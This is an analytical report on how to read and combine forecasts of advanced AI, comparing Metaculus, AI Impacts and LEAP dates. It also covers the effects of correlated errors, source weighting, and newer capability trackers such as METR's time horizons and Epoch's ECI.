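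Some bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, though they can't win prizes. Metaculus (2026) describes this seasonal contest as its most popular tournament for people. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars and estimates that it took him under 150 hours. His system beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

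The result is less decisive than a win over the Pros would be, because the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter and luck strongly affects placings in a single contest with hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

Persistence also helps in the Cup, because points depend on how close forecasts are to the truth and for how long, and a bot can answer every question. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551, in the top 7%. But among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 37th, well below the middle. Persistence alone can't explain first place, however, since some human entrants were just as persistent.

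### What this changes about a crowd forecast

In September 2025, a developer using the name lsabor (2025) proposed that Metaculus stop excluding bots by default from the community prediction on new questions. Metaculus's tournament page for spring 2026 still referred to a "human community prediction", but that label is becoming less exact because top human forecasters now use AI for research and analysis. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

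A crowd's average forecast can get worse even as individual forecasts improve, because averaging doesn't cancel shared errors. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically a tenth of one person's. If they all consult the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average is about 71% of one person's. The average of 1,900 forecasts would then be hardly more accurate than the average of 20.

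Bots can also depend on human crowds. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current prediction market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price they were given. A bot could score well on such questions mostly by repeating human traders' beliefs. If human forecasters then relied on that bot, the same opinion would be counted twice.

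A crowd's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the spring 2026 tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2 against the Pros, and adding dozens of weaker bots made the result clearly worse. In the AI Progress Tournament, scores were no better on questions with 100 forecasters than on those with 25.

### From short questions to distant dates

Almost all of this evidence comes from short-term questions. Dillon's yes-or-no questions lasted a median of 77 days, and the Cup covers four months. In 2023, Metaculus's track record page allowed a rough test of longer-term forecasts, because it could score the community prediction as it stood at different times before each question resolved. The number of questions is in parentheses.

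| Time before resolution | Community's Brier score on AI | On all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) |
| 6 months | 0.240 (21) | 0.127 (777) |
| 1 year | 0.254 (13) | 0.145 (334) |
| 3 years | 0.292 (1) | 0.133 (57) |
| 5 years | – | 0.278 (8) |

A year ahead, the community did no better on AI than someone who always said 50%. But the one-year row has only 13 questions, and each row contains a different set. The retired Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 a year ahead, so people's forecasts may have contained better information than the community prediction suggested. Open Philanthropy also found no drop in accuracy between tournament questions that closed less than a year before their answers and those that closed about two years before. It is unclear from this evidence how quickly accuracy falls, and there is almost no evidence on AI forecasts made more than three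 years ahead.

The forecast for general AI is harder to check than any of these because it will have only one outcome. In October 2026, the median forecast was 2030. If the first such system arrives in 2035, the forecast could still have been sound, since 2035 was within the middle half of its probability distribution. Judging calibration requires many resolved forecasts over similar time spans, and Metaculus is too young to have them.

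The record also doesn't show whether the date should be moved earlier or later. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, which would make the date too late. But the question also requires a robotic demonstration and someone willing to run the tests, and developments that depended on people's efforts have sometimes arrived later than forecasters expected. The evidence that the range is too narrow is stronger. Dillon found that only one numeric result in eight fell inside the middle half of the forecast curve. The tournament results were closer to good calibration, but when forecasters there expected too much progress, the true value was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

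## Reading the sources together

Metaculus, AI Impacts and LEAP have published dates for advanced AI that run from 2027 to 2050. Someone who needs one answer can't get it by picking the middle date, because the dates are for different events. Suppose a labor ministry wants to know how likely it is that by 2039 AI will be able to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. It could proceed like this:

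1. Write down the event and the date that matter for the decision.
2. Turn each source's forecast into a probability of that event by that date, and remove any conditions attached to it.
3. Find out where each source got its information, and count shared information once.
4. Average the results, then repeat with different weights.
5. Check whether newer measurements have overtaken the forecasts.

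### Four dates for different events

The table uses the Metaculus dates as of 26 October 2026. As recently as July, they were 2028 and 2032. The AI Impacts date is the one Portfolio reports for HLMI.

| Source | 50% date | Event | When people answered | Who answered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | One system meets four conditions, including exploring an Atari game | Continuously, up to October 2026 | About 1,800 people who chose to | The question resolves normally |
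| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 | One system meets four harder conditions, including assembling a model car | Continuously, up to October 2026 | About 1,900 people who chose to | The question resolves normally |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | Authors from six AI conferences and journals | Science continues without major disruption |
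| LEAP, AGI | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | Invited experts | It happens before 2100 |

Without the condition, LEAP's forecast works out to about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), rising to 50% by roughly 2057, as calculated earlier from the Forecasting Research Institute's results.

This calculation assumes that the experts who think AGI is likely this century are also the ones who expect it soon. If the experts rank in the same order on both questions, the product of the two medians is exactly the median expert's overall chance. If they don't, it can be far off, as with these three invented experts:

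| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Eli | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Farah | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median overall chance is 16%. Real experts' answers are probably more consistent than this, since someone who expects fast progress will tend to give high answers to both questions. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each expert's two answers and publishing the median of the products.

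### How much definitions and timing explain

Without its condition, LEAP's date is about 15 years later than AI Impacts' 2042, although the definitions suggest the opposite order. AI Impacts' HLMI must do physical tasks and be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's AGI only has to do non-physical work and can cost more than a person. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree it exists, which might account for a few years of the gap.

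The difference in survey dates doesn't explain the gap either. AI Impacts' respondents answered about 16 months before LEAP's, and the HLMI date had just shifted five years closer in 14 months. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2036 by LEAP's survey, and the gap would have been over 20 years.

Wording could explain the whole difference between the LEAP and AI Impacts dates. LEAP's question is about occupations, like AI Impacts' question on full automation of labor, for which the date is 2098. LEAP's date of 2057 falls between AI Impacts' two dates, so the two groups of respondents could hold much the same opinions.

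AI Impacts and Metaculus may not disagree much either. If the HLMI date kept moving at the same speed, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026, only about four years after the Metaculus date for general AI. HLMI requires doing every task, which is much harder than meeting Metaculus's four conditions, and that difference could easily explain the remaining gap. But this relies on a guess about how the researchers' opinions have changed since 2024, and Metaculus's dates have moved in both directions over that period.

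The gap of about 27 years between Metaculus and LEAP is harder to explain. Timing accounts for only about two of those years, because the Metaculus date for general AI was still in autumn 2032 when LEAP's panel answered. The definitions also differ, but much of the gap seems to be real disagreement, because the Metaculus forecasts also imply a superintelligent AI in early 2030, or in mid-2037 if the delay after weakly general AI is at the upper quartile of 117 months. These implied dates are rough, but a superintelligent AI could presumably do any office job, so the Metaculus forecasters seem to expect something like LEAP's event in the 2030s.

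Different groups also disagree when they answer the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares American adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The employees know the technology better, but they also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial interest in its success.

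Experts on one panel can be nearly as far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave a 30% chance.

The ministry may also need to reconsider the event it wrote down. In the same wave as the AGI question, LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 24% that AI's effect on society by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. The 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, many of these experts apparently think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict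 definition of AGI.

### One observation counted twice

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress has sped up, and then sees a report that is three times as likely to appear if it has. The reader should raise that estimate to 75%. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise it to 90%, but one that only repeats the first should leave it at 75%.

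The AI Index takes its figure that 88% of organizations use AI from McKinsey, so a briefing that cites both is citing one survey twice. Its count of notable models comes from Epoch AI's database, so citing both for that number has the same problem. Forecasters who read the Index and then change their predicted dates add their own interpretation, but no new measurement.

METR's chart of time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models can complete, is used much more widely. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, based partly on METR's chart. LEAP's Wave 8 included two questions about METR's time horizon alongside the one about AGI, so its panelists probably had the chart in mind too. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several famous forecasts, including the original AI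 2027 scenario, use METR's concept and data. If the chart exaggerates progress, all of these forecasts could be too early for the same reason.

AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, before METR first published the chart in March 2025. Their answers are the oldest of the three, but this error can't have affected them.

A third chain concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5.

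METR's figure is higher because it adds data on unreleased models, so the two figures are largely one measurement with an update, and METR's doesn't independently confirm the company's claim. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies the index as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. If he is right, a rise in Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's chart isn't a separate confirmation either.

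METR added other kinds of evidence, including interviews and data on computing power. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Readers can't assess most of this evidence because Anthropic removed the parts that METR considered most useful.

### Averaging and weighting

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, and weighting forecasters by their past record seems to have helped Metaculus on yes-or-no questions about AI. Both methods work less well when forecasters make the same mistakes.

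Suppose two sources forecast the same date. Neither tends to be early or late, but the first is typically wrong by four years and the second by six. The weight on the first source that makes the combined error smallest is:

best weight = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors, 4 and 6, and ρ is the correlation between them.

| Correlation | Error of the better source alone | Error with equal weights | Error with the best weights | Best weight on the better source |
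|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 years | 3.6 years | 3.3 years | 69% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4.4 years | 3.9 years | 86% |
| 0.67 | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.0 years | 100% |

If the errors are independent, even a simple average of the two sources is more accurate than the better source alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple average is less accurate than the better source alone, and even the best weights improve on that source only slightly. At 0.67, adding the second source doesn't help.

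No forecast of general AI has reached its predicted date, so nobody knows how large the errors in these forecasts typically are or how correlated they are across sources. Giving the sources roughly equal weight is therefore a sensible starting point for the long-range dates, but their average doesn't merit much more confidence than a single source.

Combining the sources also requires choices before any weighting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting curves to AI Impacts' answers and aggregating them require judgment. The ministry must also use judgment when combining whole sources, because it needs each one's probability for 2039 and most of them published forecasts for other dates.

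| Source | Starting point | Adjustment | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | Multiply by 80% | 20% |
| AI Impacts | About 44% for HLMI and 12% for full automation of labor | Average the two wordings | 28% |
| Metaculus | About 80% for general AI | Multiply by 50% | 40% |

Only LEAP's row comes directly from published figures. The 44% is based on the assumption that the HLMI curve rises by two percentage points a year just before 2042, its average rate between 2027 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 12% is a guess based on that survey's 10% chance of full automation by 2037. AI Impacts' events include physical work, so its 28% may be too low for the ministry's question. For Metaculus, the 80% comes from extending a curve that reaches 75% in October 2036. The 50% is a judgment of the chance that a system able to assemble a model car and pass three other tests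 could also outperform nearly every professional by 2039.

Weighting the three estimates equally gives 29%. Giving half the weight to LEAP, whose event is the closest match, and a quarter to each of the others gives 27%, while giving half to Metaculus gives 32%. The adjustments matter much more than the weights. A ministry that averaged the published figures of 25% for LEAP, 44% for HLMI and 80% for Metaculus would have reached 50%. Changing the 50% judgment for Metaculus to 20% or 80% moves the equal-weight answer to 21% or 37%. A reasonable summary is a chance of between one in five and two in five, and the ministry should publish the assumptions with it.

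### Checking yearly figures against newer trackers

The AI Index's best result on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, 84.6%, dates from February 2026, so readers should look for later records before quoting it. By late October, the median Metaculus forecast for the highest score before 2027 was 96.5%, with the middle half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. Although a forecast can't replace a test result, this one strongly suggests that the February score is out of date.

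Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks become saturated. Because models are not all tested on the same benchmarks, the method has to estimate both how hard the benchmarks are and how capable the models are, and both estimates can be wrong. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change meant to give better-justified estimates of this uncertainty.

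In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That was above the level predicted by the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AI Index's comparison of American and Chinese models dates from March, when the leading American model was Claude Opus 4.6, so it compares older systems. The new record doesn't show whether the gap between the countries has grown. Measuring that would also require the best Chinese model's score on the same version of the index used for the record.

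A single overall score also leaves out differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than Astra overall but 167 on software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write code.

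METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score, but a horizon of three hours doesn't mean that AI can do any three-hour task. Software can check most of METR's tasks, and models have improved fastest at this kind of task because developers can train them on it.

METR has been trying to correct this. The full title of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The team added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The times for the longest tasks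 are estimates, so the top of the scale is less certain than the bottom.

Records of real work provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In May, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. Five months later, agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of the tasks of similar length. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some kinds of code.

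Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the difference is growing. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on the success rate used. Naam finds that the length of task agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at success rates of around a quarter to a third more than doubled in seven months. These are one company's estimates of its own work, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

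### Weights for three uses

A description of the present should rest almost entirely on dated measurements made under known conditions, and not at all on long-range forecasts. Those measurements are a benchmark's own leaderboard or the ECI for what models can do, and the Census Bureau's survey for how many American businesses use AI. The AI Index is most useful for finding the original source of a figure and for subjects that no frequent tracker covers. Companies' records of their own work deserve some weight, but their employees' impressions deserve very little. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup doesn't make the whole company that much faster.

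For forecasts one or two years ahead, recent trends deserve the most weight, followed by the median short-range forecasts from LEAP and Metaculus. A reader can reasonably raise the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts somewhat for benchmarks, but the record gives no reason to raise them for adoption or economic effects. The AI Impacts survey answers deserve little weight because they are two years old. Benaich's predictions are more useful as a list of events to watch for.

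The choice of trend matters even over two years. METR estimated that Anthropic is now progressing 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, so the next two years could bring as much progress as 2.6 to 6 years did at the earlier pace. That range applies to one company and to well-defined tasks. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

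For forecasts decades ahead, LEAP, AI Impacts and Metaculus should get similar weight once their figures describe the same event. LEAP has the clearest definition for questions about office work, AI Impacts has the largest group of researchers, and Metaculus has the most recent answers. The AI Index, the State of AI Report and the trackers describe the current state of AI and deserve almost no weight in estimating when the event will happen.

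Even a good forecast of when AI will be able to do certain work doesn't predict when people will lose their jobs. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three years. These are one blogger's estimates, but the ministry also needs a forecast of this delay, and none of the four dates includes one.
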